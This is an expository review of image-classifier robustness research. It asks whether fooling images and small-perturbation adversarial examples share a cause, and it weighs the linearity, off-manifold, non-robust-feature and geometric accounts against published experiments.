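# Do fooling images and small-perturbation adversarial examples share one cause?

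## What are the two failures, and what would a shared cause be?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. The successful ones are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights that a training procedure fits to a large collection of labelled pictures. They classify new photographs very well, but they fail in two ways that people do not. A change too faint to notice can make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. A classifier can also label a picture that looks like television static or an abstract pattern as a familiar object, with near certainty. The papers that made these two failures famous appeared in December 2013 and December 2014, and researchers have often extended an explanation of one failure to the other.

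### From pixels to confidence

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey picture and three for a colour one. Most experiments on the two failures use one of three datasets. MNIST holds handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so each picture is a point in 784 dimensions. CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in ten classes, and each photograph has 3,072 dimensions. ImageNet has 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes, and many networks receive them at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 dimensions.

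From these numbers the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits S into probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(S_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(S_k(x))

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. The probabilities add up to one over the listed classes, even for a picture that belongs to none of them, so the closest the network can come to "none of these" is an even spread. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits. With ten classes, a logit that is 10 above nine equal others gives a confidence of 99.96%, whether the logits are all high or all low. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, met this problem when they tried to generate a picture typical of each class. A search can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' logits, and they got clearer pictures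 by raising the class's own logit instead.

The main tool for finding either failure is the input gradient, which measures how the loss, a logit or a probability would change if each pixel changed slightly. Training uses backpropagation to compute how the loss (the measure of error against the given label) would change if each weight changed slightly. The same procedure computes the input gradient when the weights are held fixed. A search that follows this gradient in small steps can raise or lower any of these quantities.

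A norm measures how far such a search has moved. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A perturbation budget, epsilon, caps one of these norms. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which lets every colour value move by 8 of its 255 levels. Even if all 3,072 values change by the full 8 levels, the squared L2 distance is only about 3. By comparison, the average squared distance between two points drawn at random from the same space is 512. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses this average as a reference for judging closeness.

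### Small changes that flip a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r, in the L2 norm, such that the network labels x + r as l and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Because solving this exactly is hard, they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label l, and searched for a weight at which the label just flipped. They found a barely visible change that worked for every image they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labeled every photograph in one set "ostrich" after an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two brightness levels out of 255.

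Their MNIST results rule out the simplest explanation, that the networks cannot cope with any disturbance. In a small network with two hidden layers, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training digits to 0%. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labeled 51% of them correctly. The direction of the change causes the errors, and random noise almost never points in a harmful direction.

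Later work mostly drops the search for the smallest change and fixes a budget instead. An attack succeeds if it finds any change within the budget that makes the classifier give a wrong label. The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes the input gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss:

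x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The best-known small-perturbation example starts with a picture of a panda. Goodfellow's *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* gives the network's confidence in "panda" as 60% before a single step changes the pixels, and its confidence in "gibbon" as 99% afterward. The change is too small to alter the image once a computer stores it at 8 bits per value. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried. This is only an upper estimate, because a better attack may make the network misclassify more images.

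### Unrecognizable images with confident labels

A year after Szegedy and colleagues, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, let a search produce any image, without starting from a photograph, to see what a network would classify as a lion or a digit 3. They tested a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet and a LeNet that misclassifies 0.94% of MNIST digits, both ordinary networks of good quality.

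The main search method was an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps an archive of the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks an image from the archive, mutates it at random and runs the result through the network. If the network assigns the new image a higher probability for some class than it assigned that class's archived image, the new image replaces the archived one. The search uses no gradients and covers all thousand ImageNet classes at once.

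The results depend heavily on how the algorithm encodes an image. Under direct encoding, every pixel value is a separate gene that starts as random noise and mutates independently, so the images look like static. The other encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small function that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The function is built from pieces such as sine waves and bell curves, so its images have symmetry and repetition. Nguyen and colleagues included this encoding because they hoped it would produce images that both people and networks recognize. It had already done so on a website where people bred CPPN images by picking the ones they liked. Users had produced recognizable objects, and AlexNet's first guess often fitted the name they had chosen.

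When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to fool an MNIST network, directly encoded static reached 99.99% confidence for every digit in fewer than 50 generations. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% for both static and patterns. ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations, the median for static was only 21.59%, although it passed 99% for 45 of the thousand classes. Patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as the network's median of 86.7% on real validation photographs that it classifies correctly. Its median across all validation photographs was 60.3%.

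Dogs and cats were an exception, with clearly lower confidence. Nguyen and colleagues offered two compatible explanations, both based on ImageNet having well over a hundred dog and cat classes. The network has seen more pictures of dogs and cats, so it may have learned them better. The softmax may also make the task harder, because an image has to score high for one breed of spaniel and low for all similar breeds.

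The patterns contained features associated with their target classes. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some copies of a repeated motif, confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been adding evidence for the class. This kind of search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from other classes, and it doesn't reward assembling them into an object.

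Nguyen and colleagues' third method was gradient ascent, which starts from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and follows the input gradient of one class's probability until that probability reaches 99.99%. They adapted it from Simonyan and colleagues, who had started from a blank image and penalized large pixel values to get pictures people could interpret. With a similar penalty, Nguyen and colleagues also got more recognizable images, at a slightly lower average confidence of 98.6%. How such an image looks therefore depends partly on the search, so its appearance alone is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

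Evidence on whether people can recognize these images is mixed. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the evolved patterns and asked which of two labels a machine had chosen. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also did better than chance at matching ImageNet static to its labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement than the 74% suggested. When people could choose from all 48 labels, they agreed with the network on about 10% of the images, and none of the 335 participants agreed with it on a majority. When the wrong options shared a colour or shape with the image, agreement was 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Agreement was at chance for static that Dujmović and colleagues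 made themselves by gradient steps. A few of the evolved patterns, such as a chain-link fence, plainly show the thing they are named after and should not count as fooling images. The median of 88.11% therefore covers some images that people can name, but such images do not explain all of the network's confident labels, since it also gives them to static made by gradient steps.

This second kind of image has several names. Goodfellow and colleagues used the term "rubbish class" examples for inputs that a person would place in none of the categories, and treated fooling images as a revival of that older idea. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, use "distal adversarials" for images that look nothing like the training data, typically like noise, and still get a confident label. These definitions differ slightly in emphasis,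 but "fooling image" can cover them all, meaning an image that people cannot recognize as any class but that a classifier labels with high confidence. Zhou and Firestone, like many others, call both failures "adversarial". Since the question is whether the two share a cause, it is safer to reserve "adversarial example" for a correctly classified image plus a small change that makes the label wrong.

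### The two recipes side by side

| | Adversarial example | Fooling image |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An image the network classifies correctly | Noise, a blank or average image, or a simple pattern |
| Limit on distance | A small budget, for example 8/255 per pixel value | None, apart from the valid range of pixel values |
| Right answer | The original label | No class, so low confidence in all of them |
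| What counts as an error | Any other label comes out on top, however narrowly | Some class gets a probability above a chosen threshold |

Fooling images and small-perturbation adversarial examples can be found by nearly the same search. Goodfellow and colleagues made fooling images for a CIFAR-10 network by starting from random noise and taking a single gradient step towards a chosen class. This is almost the same computation as FGSM, which starts from a real image instead of noise. Averaged over the ten classes, the step succeeded about 75% of the time, where success meant that the network gave the chosen class a probability above one half.

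An older attack shows how a search for small-perturbation adversarial examples can become a search for fooling images. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes an attack that lowers a malware detector's score by gradient descent while staying within a maximum distance of the original file. The paper warns that the descent can drift into regions with almost no data, where training hardly constrains the score. A file there might or might not get past the detector, so the attack includes a term that pulls the search back towards real examples. A search for fooling images needs neither this term nor the distance limit, so it can go wherever the network gives a confident output.

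It is also less clear what a good classifier should do with an image that has no true label. According to *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018), when gradient ascent starts from noise, either a robust model's confidence should stay low or the noise should come to resemble a real member of the class. If the noise becomes a recognizable horse, it is no longer a fooling image, however confidently the model labels it a horse.

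The confidence threshold also varies between studies, from 50% in Goodfellow and colleagues to 99.99% in the gradient ascent of Nguyen and colleagues. Salvatore and colleagues use 90%. They note that networks trained to resist small perturbations are only 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while standard networks often exceed 95%. A 90% threshold is therefore much harder for a robust network to reach than for a standard one, and comparisons of how easily networks are fooled should account for this.

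By definition, a classifier can have either failure without the other. If its output is constant within the perturbation budget around every natural image but highly confident everywhere else, it has no adversarial examples but any number of fooling images. A classifier has many adversarial examples and no fooling images if its predictions approach equal probabilities for all classes away from natural images, but its class boundaries pass very close to half of those images. Whether the two failures share a cause therefore depends on the networks people actually train.

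Those networks do have both failures. Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 0%. Starting from random noise, they used gradient ascent to produce images for every class that the network classified with over 90% confidence, though the images still looked like noise. They found the same with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a line of text. A real photograph scores about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. Gradient ascent produced images that looked like noise but scored 0.6, both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of gibberish. CLIP computes this score for a single picture and text, without a softmax over a list of classes, so the forced choice in softmax cannot fully explain fooling images.

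### Three meanings of "one cause"

People who say the two failures have one cause can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

They may mean that one property of the model is sufficient for both failures, so that any classifier with that property will have both adversarial examples and fooling images. A theorem can establish this, and so can a simple model in which the property is the only possible cause. Sufficiency is a fairly weak sense of "cause", since each failure might also arise in other ways. A property can also be sufficient but too vague to explain anything. "The network is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data" covers both failures, but it doesn't predict how small a change will flip a label or explain why static should get a confident label.

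A stronger claim is that removing the property removes both failures. This claim matters to anyone who wants to repair a network, and training experiments can test it directly. The most important is adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst perturbation found within the budget around each training image, with the original label kept. Another is to retrain a network with fooling images as a class of their own, as Nguyen and colleagues did. If the training fixes one failure but not the other, the failures may have separate causes, or the training may have removed the shared property only where it was applied, for instance close to the training images. Telling these apart requires measuring the property both near the data and far from it.

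The third claim is that one measurable quantity predicts both failures. Across networks, the quantity should track both robust accuracy and how readily each network labels unrecognizable images with confidence. This claim is convenient to test because it needs only existing networks, but it provides the least evidence about causes. Networks that differ in robustness usually differ in their training too, and training may drive the quantity and both failures together. The test also risks being circular, because a quantity computed from a network's fooling images will naturally be related to fooling images. The more informative test is whether that quantity also predicts adversarial examples.

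There is enough evidence to put four accounts of a shared cause to all three tests. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute both failures to excessive linearity. Many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in a logit, and the same linear growth makes logits extreme far from the data. This is mainly a claim that linearity is sufficient to produce the failures. A second account holds that both kinds of image lie off the data manifold, the thin region where natural images are assumed to lie, and that training leaves the network's output there almost unconstrained. Nguyen and colleagues favoured a version of this for fooling images, arguing that a network which learns only to separate classes never learns which inputs are plausible. If they are right, a model that does learn this should avoid both failures. The third account holds that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict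 the label on real images but that a small perturbation can reverse, and that a fooling image might be little more than a collection of such patterns. The fourth and most recent account is geometric. Salvatore and colleagues propose that the region a network confidently assigns to a class is so large that it passes close to every photograph and consists mostly of noise. They make the testable prediction that networks in which this region fills more dimensions have lower robust accuracy.

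## Does excessive linearity produce both failures?

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are highly nonlinear, which might leave tiny pockets of wrong labels densely scattered among the right ones. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks respond too linearly to their inputs. They started with a classifier that has no hidden layers, for which the same few lines of algebra apply to both fooling images and adversarial examples.

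### Both failures in one linear model

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. The score is w·x, where x is the list of n pixel values and w is the list of weights, and the sign of the score decides the label. Adding a change η to the image alters the score by exactly w·η, whatever the image shows. If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the most damaging change moves every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. All the products then push the same way, and the score shifts by

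w·η = ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight. The cap on each pixel value stays the same however large the picture is, but the number of contributions grows with n. This is the FGSM step, and for a linear model no other change within the budget does more damage.

An image of the usual ImageNet size has n = 150,528 pixel values. Suppose half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01, so that they sum to zero and a uniform change in brightness has no effect. With ε at one brightness level, or 1/255, the aligned change shifts the score by 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9. Confidence in a two-class model is 1/(1 + e^−|score|), so this shift can take an image with a score of −3 from 95% confidence in one class to 95% in the other. If each pixel value instead goes up or down by one level at random, most contributions cancel. The typical shift is then 0.01 × √150,528 / 255,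 or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller. This is why random noise did so little damage to the networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested.

The same model also labels random noise with confidence. If every pixel value is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the scores are typically about m · √n in size, or 3.9, which corresponds to 98% confidence. About 57% of such noise images get a confidence above 90%, though they contain nothing from either class.

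The two effects depend on different norms of the weights. The aligned change shifts the score by ε times the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1,505 here. The typical size of the score for noise is the noise's standard deviation times the L2 norm, which is 3.9 here. The L2 norm is always at least the L1 norm divided by √n, where n is the number of weights, so any linear model of this size that an aligned change can shift by 5.9 must also give unit noise a typical score of at least 3.9. However, a model that gives noise such scores may barely respond to the aligned change. If all the weight is on 100 pixel values, with weights of ±0.388, unit noise still gets scores of about 3.9, but the aligned change shifts the score by only 0.15. Linearity makes both failures possible, but whether a small ε is enough for an adversarial example depends on how widely the weights are spread.

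Unit Gaussian noise is not a valid image because many of its values lie outside the range from 0 to 1. Noise spread evenly over that range has a standard deviation of 0.29, so its typical score is only 1.1, and about 5% of such images pass 90% confidence. One aligned step of 1/255 then adds 5.9 to the score, which takes more than 99.9% of the images past 90%. A fooling image made this way depends on the L1 norm of the weights, as an adversarial example does, whereas the score of plain noise depends on their L2 norm and the strength of the noise.

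### Testing the account on trained networks

Most parts of a deep network are close to linear, though the network as a whole is not. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and a maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Designers chose such units because they are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that if networks are nearly linear, input changes computed as though the networks were exactly linear should fool them, and so should inputs far from the data. They attacked several normally trained models with FGSM. They also gave the models samples of unit Gaussian noise (10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10) and counted an error whenever any class got a probability above one half.

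| Model | Errors under FGSM | Mean confidence when wrong | Errors on Gaussian noise | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear), MNIST | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with independent sigmoids, MNIST | not given | not given | 68% | 87.9% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 87.15% | 96.6% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
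| RBF network, MNIST | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% | none |

The FGSM budget was 0.25 on MNIST, a quarter of the full pixel range. Perturbations of that size are plainly visible, but people still read the digits easily because almost all the pixels are black or white. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 0.1, applied to images preprocessed to have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

Every model with a linear or nearly linear response fails both tests, as expected if excessive linearity causes both failures. But softmax regression, the only exactly linear model in the table, has the most errors under FGSM and fewer errors on noise than any of the maxout networks. The degree of linearity therefore cannot be all that matters. The size of the weights also matters, as in the worked example, and so does how the hidden layers transform noise.

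Following a single line through the space of images gives more direct evidence. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 along its FGSM direction by varying amounts and plotted all ten logits, which changed almost linearly over long stretches. A moderate step produced a stable wrong label. Further along the line, where the picture was no longer a digit, the predictions became extreme. Goodfellow shows the same pattern for a photograph of a car, scaling the perturbation from −10 to 10. On these lines, both failures come from the same nearly linear growth of the logits, at different distances.

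Linearity also helps to explain why an adversarial example made on one model often fools another. If different networks all learn something close to the same linear classifier, the same changes should push them towards the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two simpler models, softmax regression and an RBF network, on adversarial examples that a maxout network misclassified. When softmax regression also made a mistake, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Averaging models gave little protection, which is consistent with this explanation because an average of linear functions is also linear. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble.

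The false labels given to noise are heavily concentrated in certain classes, which the simple model does not predict. On MNIST, 45.3% of the maxout network's false positives were labeled as fives and none as eights. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were labeled as frogs, and five of the ten classes, including airplanes and horses, never appeared. Another network that Goodfellow tested classified about 70% of noise samples as horses. In the worked example, noise is equally likely to land in either class because its average score is zero. The absence of some classes across thousands of samples suggests that noise produces a steady response in the hidden layers, much as a texture would, and that the later layers turn this response into evidence for particular classes.

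A search can still reach the other classes. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single gradient step from noise and produced the target class every time for frogs and trucks, and 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. The network had never labeled plain noise as a truck. The difference between the two norms again explains the result, because a gradient step adds up a small contribution from every pixel toward the chosen class, while plain noise gets whatever label the network happens to give it. Similarly, a maxout network that had learned to reject Gaussian noise still failed after the noise was moved one gradient-sign step.

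### Strong noise and RBF networks

The noise in these experiments was very strong. On MNIST, unit Gaussian noise has an L2 norm of about 28, the square root of 784, whereas a real digit has a norm of about 9. About two thirds of the noise values fall below 0 or above 1, outside the legal pixel range. In lecture slides, Goodfellow (2016) calls a perturbation with a norm of 3.96 small and gives 7 as the usual size, which corresponds to a budget of 0.25 on MNIST. The noise is four times that size. It fooled the networks, which shows that they extrapolate confidently, but not how often they would mislabel static that a camera or a file could contain. In the worked example, keeping the noise within the legal range cuts the share of confident labels from 57% to 5%. The static that Nguyen and colleagues evolved is stronger evidence for legal images, although it took a search to find.

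RBF networks are the natural control because their response is not linear. Each unit stores a point, and its output falls off exponentially with the squared distance from that point, so all the class scores are close to zero far from every stored point. The RBF network made no errors on Gaussian noise, as the linear account predicts for a model whose scores fade with distance.

The RBF network did much less well on adversarial examples, giving the wrong label to 55.4% of the FGSM images. Goodfellow and colleagues nevertheless call RBF networks naturally immune, because the mean confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. Low confidence is useful because a user could reject the uncertain cases, but the labels are still wrong. Removing the linear response therefore fixed the failure on fooling images but left much of the failure on adversarial examples.

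A second weakness of the comparison is that the RBF network differed from the maxout network in two ways, its nonlinear units and its ability to reject every class. Its confidence of 1.2% shows that its class probabilities did not have to sum to one, since ten probabilities that do cannot all be below 10%. The table's row for independent sigmoids gives an idea of how much the second difference matters. A sigmoid turns each logit into a separate probability, so the classes no longer compete. Replacing the softmax with sigmoids reduced the maxout network's errors on noise from 98.35% to 68%, a substantial drop, but most of the failure remained.

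Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to separate these factors for small perturbations. They trained classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and attacked them with FGSM. Classifiers with more weight decay were less confident on the attacked images, but the effect on accuracy was inconclusive. Replacing the softmax with sigmoids also lowered confidence. Accuracy was higher than with the softmax under attacks with ε below 0.1, but lower under stronger ones. In these experiments, linearity and the forced choice explain why the mistakes are confident better than they explain why the label changes. However, weight decay makes a classifier less steep without making it less linear, so varying it tests only part of the linear account.

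RBF behaviour is also hard to build into a strong classifier. RBF units respond to a specific location and tolerate little variation, so a shallow network of them generalizes poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with quadratic units, but every one that resisted adversarial perturbation had a high error rate on its training data.

### Does a larger picture make the problem worse?

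In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object to the derivation's reliance on the factor n. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n grows, the ordinary score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the shift stays the same size relative to the score it has to overcome.

They tested this on handwritten threes and sevens with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. One version used the original 28 by 28 images and the other used the same images enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little noise added to both. Each misclassified 2.7% of clean digits. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The attack was therefore no easier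 with more than 50 times as many dimensions.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives equal weight to every pixel in the right half, so an image that reaches the class boundary has a mid-grey right half, which people would also find ambiguous. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, even with 10,000 pixels. A weaker claim could still be true, that linear models have adversarial examples when the total size of their weights is large compared with the scores that separate the classes. Tanay and Griffin themselves attribute adversarial examples to the class boundary tilting until it lies close to the data.

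The reply to the scaling objection depends on how weights change as pictures get larger. An enlarged digit contains about 51 new pixels for each old one, and a linear classifier can divide the old weight among them. The L1 norm then stays the same, and so does the damage from an aligned change. Ordinary network training does not guarantee this division. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that standard methods start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so that signals neither die out nor explode from layer to layer. Ordinary activations then do not grow with n, but an aligned change adds up n contributions proportional to 1/√n and shifts the output by an amount proportional to √n. They proved this for a wide class of ReLU networks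 at the start of training. Goodfellow and colleagues were right that the effect grows with n, but the growth they expected, proportional to n, was too fast.

In the same theorem, the L2 norm of each logit's gradient does not depend on n. If that carries over to trained networks, higher resolution should make adversarial examples easier to find but leave the typical response to noise of a given strength unchanged. The two failures would then share a cause, but resolution would affect them differently.

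Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the effect on adversarial examples persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size with the same number of weights. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but the L1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √n and the networks became more vulnerable. When they trained on attacks, the dependence on size weakened and, with enough of this training, disappeared. The networks trained this way behaved as though the images had been reduced to their original size. This fits Tanay and Griffin's result. Copied pixels do no harm to a model that divides its weights among them, but ordinary training of a deep network does not find that solution.

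More recent measurements use real detail instead of copied pixels. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues reduced high-resolution photographs of seeds and food, and computer-generated images, to four sizes between 64 and 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks, some with defences, and measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This change generally shrank as the resolution rose. For one adversarially trained network on the seed images, it fell from 0.000667 at the lowest resolution to 0.0000219 at the highest, a drop in the typical change from about 6.6 brightness levels to 1.2. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) describes the same trend for networks that tell dogs from churches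 at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side.

So the factor n matters in practice, though for a different reason than the original derivation gave. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the networks' architecture or the way high-dimensional geometry interacts with the distribution of images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues favour the first explanation, because their argument makes no assumption about the data.

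### Too straight or too steep?

Taking extra steps makes an attack much stronger than FGSM, so a network's loss can't be exactly linear within the budget. If it were, FGSM would be the best possible attack. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient in small steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. The linear approximation finds an error on most of the images, but for much of the rest, the loss curves enough that an attack has to update its direction as it goes.

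They then fine-tuned the same network on adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under 20 steps of PGD, so a single step had become almost as effective an attack as twenty. One would expect this if the loss were nearly linear, and direct measurements of its curvature were consistent with this. The network had become far more robust as it became more linear around the data, whereas the diagnosis "too linear", taken literally, predicts that greater linearity would make it less robust.

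The puzzle comes from using one word for two properties. A function can be straight, with a gradient that barely changes from place to place, and it can be steep, with a large gradient. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, separate the two with a bound on how much a perturbation δ within the budget can change the loss ℓ:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

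The first term on the right is the change that the gradient at x predicts, so it measures steepness. The second, γ, is the largest gap within the budget between the true loss and a linear extrapolation from x, so it measures how far the loss departs from linear. A network is robust at x if both terms are small. In the worked example, γ is zero for the score, so the first term accounts for the whole change. If the weights are ten times smaller, the model is still linear, but an aligned change of one brightness level shifts its score by 0.59 instead of 5.9.

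Training experiments support this reading. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalized curvature without training on adversarial examples. This raised their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under 20-step PGD at the larger budget of 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. They also proved that, if the loss is approximately quadratic near the image and the gradient stays the same, their bounds on the smallest successful perturbation shrink as curvature grows. Qin and colleagues penalized both γ and the gradient term. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 52.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, while a comparable adversarially trained network kept 49.8%.

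Qin and colleagues also found that the loss surface was less straight in networks trained against attacks of only one or two steps, where γ was around 10, than in those trained against four or more steps, where γ was around 0.1. The first group looked robust to weak attacks because the gradient at the image had become a poor guide to the loss nearby, but stronger attacks still found adversarial examples.

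These studies measure the loss, however, and Goodfellow and colleagues' argument is mainly about logits. In the worked example, the loss is a curved function of the image even though the score is linear. Its greatest curvature is a quarter of the squared L2 norm of the weights, about 3.8, and making the weights ten times smaller reduces that to 0.038. Some of the apparent straightening of the loss after adversarial training may therefore come from a gentler slope in the logits.

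In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) avoid this problem by examining the network's function itself. A ReLU network divides the space of images into pieces and is exactly linear on each. Their method finds every piece on the line between two images. They applied it to lines from test images to FGSM examples that had changed the label. These lines crossed many pieces, usually more than lines to random changes of the same size. The gradients along these lines differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. They conclude that the core assumption of the linear account is false. They too found that robustly trained networks were more linear, with up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input.

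Their result rules out the claim that an image and its adversarial counterpart usually share one linear piece. It is weaker evidence against the claim that small contributions add up. They can still add up when the gradient varies widely from piece to piece, as long as each pixel's gradient keeps its original sign more often than not between the two images. Suppose that 40% of the weights in the worked example reversed their signs, so that only 60% of the pixels still pushed the score in the intended direction. The aligned change would then shift the score by about 1.2, still nearly 80 times as much as a random change.

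Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the sum more directly. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks with different penalties and attacks, then compared the average size of each network's loss gradient with its vulnerability to PGD at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. Networks with similar gradient sizes were about equally vulnerable, however they had been trained. The L1 and L2 norms of the gradient were also almost perfectly correlated, so these networks did not behave like the linear model that concentrates its weight on 100 pixels. At least for small budgets, steepness explains most of the first failure.

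A gentler slope near the data does not necessarily prevent fooling images. With weights ten times smaller, the worked example resists changes of one brightness level, but a change of ten levels shifts its score by 5.9, as much as one level did before. Setting each pixel to black or white according to the sign of its weight still gives a score of 75. A search for fooling images can make these larger changes, so the linearity that helps against small changes becomes a problem. Steepness causes the harm near the data, while far from the data the cause is a score that keeps growing. Theorems about ReLU networks show that this growth can drive confidence towards 100%.

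### Changing the degree of nonlinearity

In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) varied a model's nonlinearity and examined both failures. They trained networks on MNIST that store 2,000 learned patterns, which they call memories. Each network measures how strongly an image overlaps with each memory, raises each positive overlap to a power, and uses the results to choose a digit. The powers they tested were 2, 3, 20 and 30, and the low ones correspond to ordinary ReLU networks. At a power of 2, a memory that overlaps with the image 10% more than another contributes 1.2 times as much. At a power of 30, it contributes about 17 times as much, so a few close matches decide the label. As the power increases, the memories change from fragments that several digits share to prototypes of single digits. Test error rises only slightly, from 1.51% at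 a power of 2 to 1.80% at 30.

Krotov and Hopfield tried to make fooling images by starting from weak Gaussian noise and following the gradient towards each digit until the search converged. Networks with powers of 2 and 3 produced speckle, while those with powers of 20 and 30 produced recognizable handwritten digits, which are not fooling images. The low-power networks classified their speckle with almost complete confidence, but the high-power networks' mean confidence on the same images was about 10%, the lowest possible value for ten classes.

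To test the other failure, they moved each test digit along the gradient towards the network's second choice until it had just crossed the class boundary. At a power of 2 or 3, the result looked like the original digit with faint speckle. At 30, it looked like a blend of two digits, or like one digit with another faintly overlaid. The network with a power of 30 also correctly classified 97% of the boundary images made on the low-power networks. This evidence suggests that both failures lessen as the power rises, and a 2021 survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, cites the result as support for the linearity hypothesis.

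The claim of robustness rests only on how the boundary images look and how poorly they transfer. The images had no perturbation budget, and the procedure stopped only once the label had changed, so every network misclassified about 99% of the images made on itself. This leaves no robust accuracy to compare with other work. The networks had no convolutional layers, and the only dataset was MNIST. A high-power network's scores also do not fade with distance as an RBF network's do. Overlaps grow as an image moves further out, and high powers amplify that growth, so finding no fooling images in this search does not rule them out far from the data.

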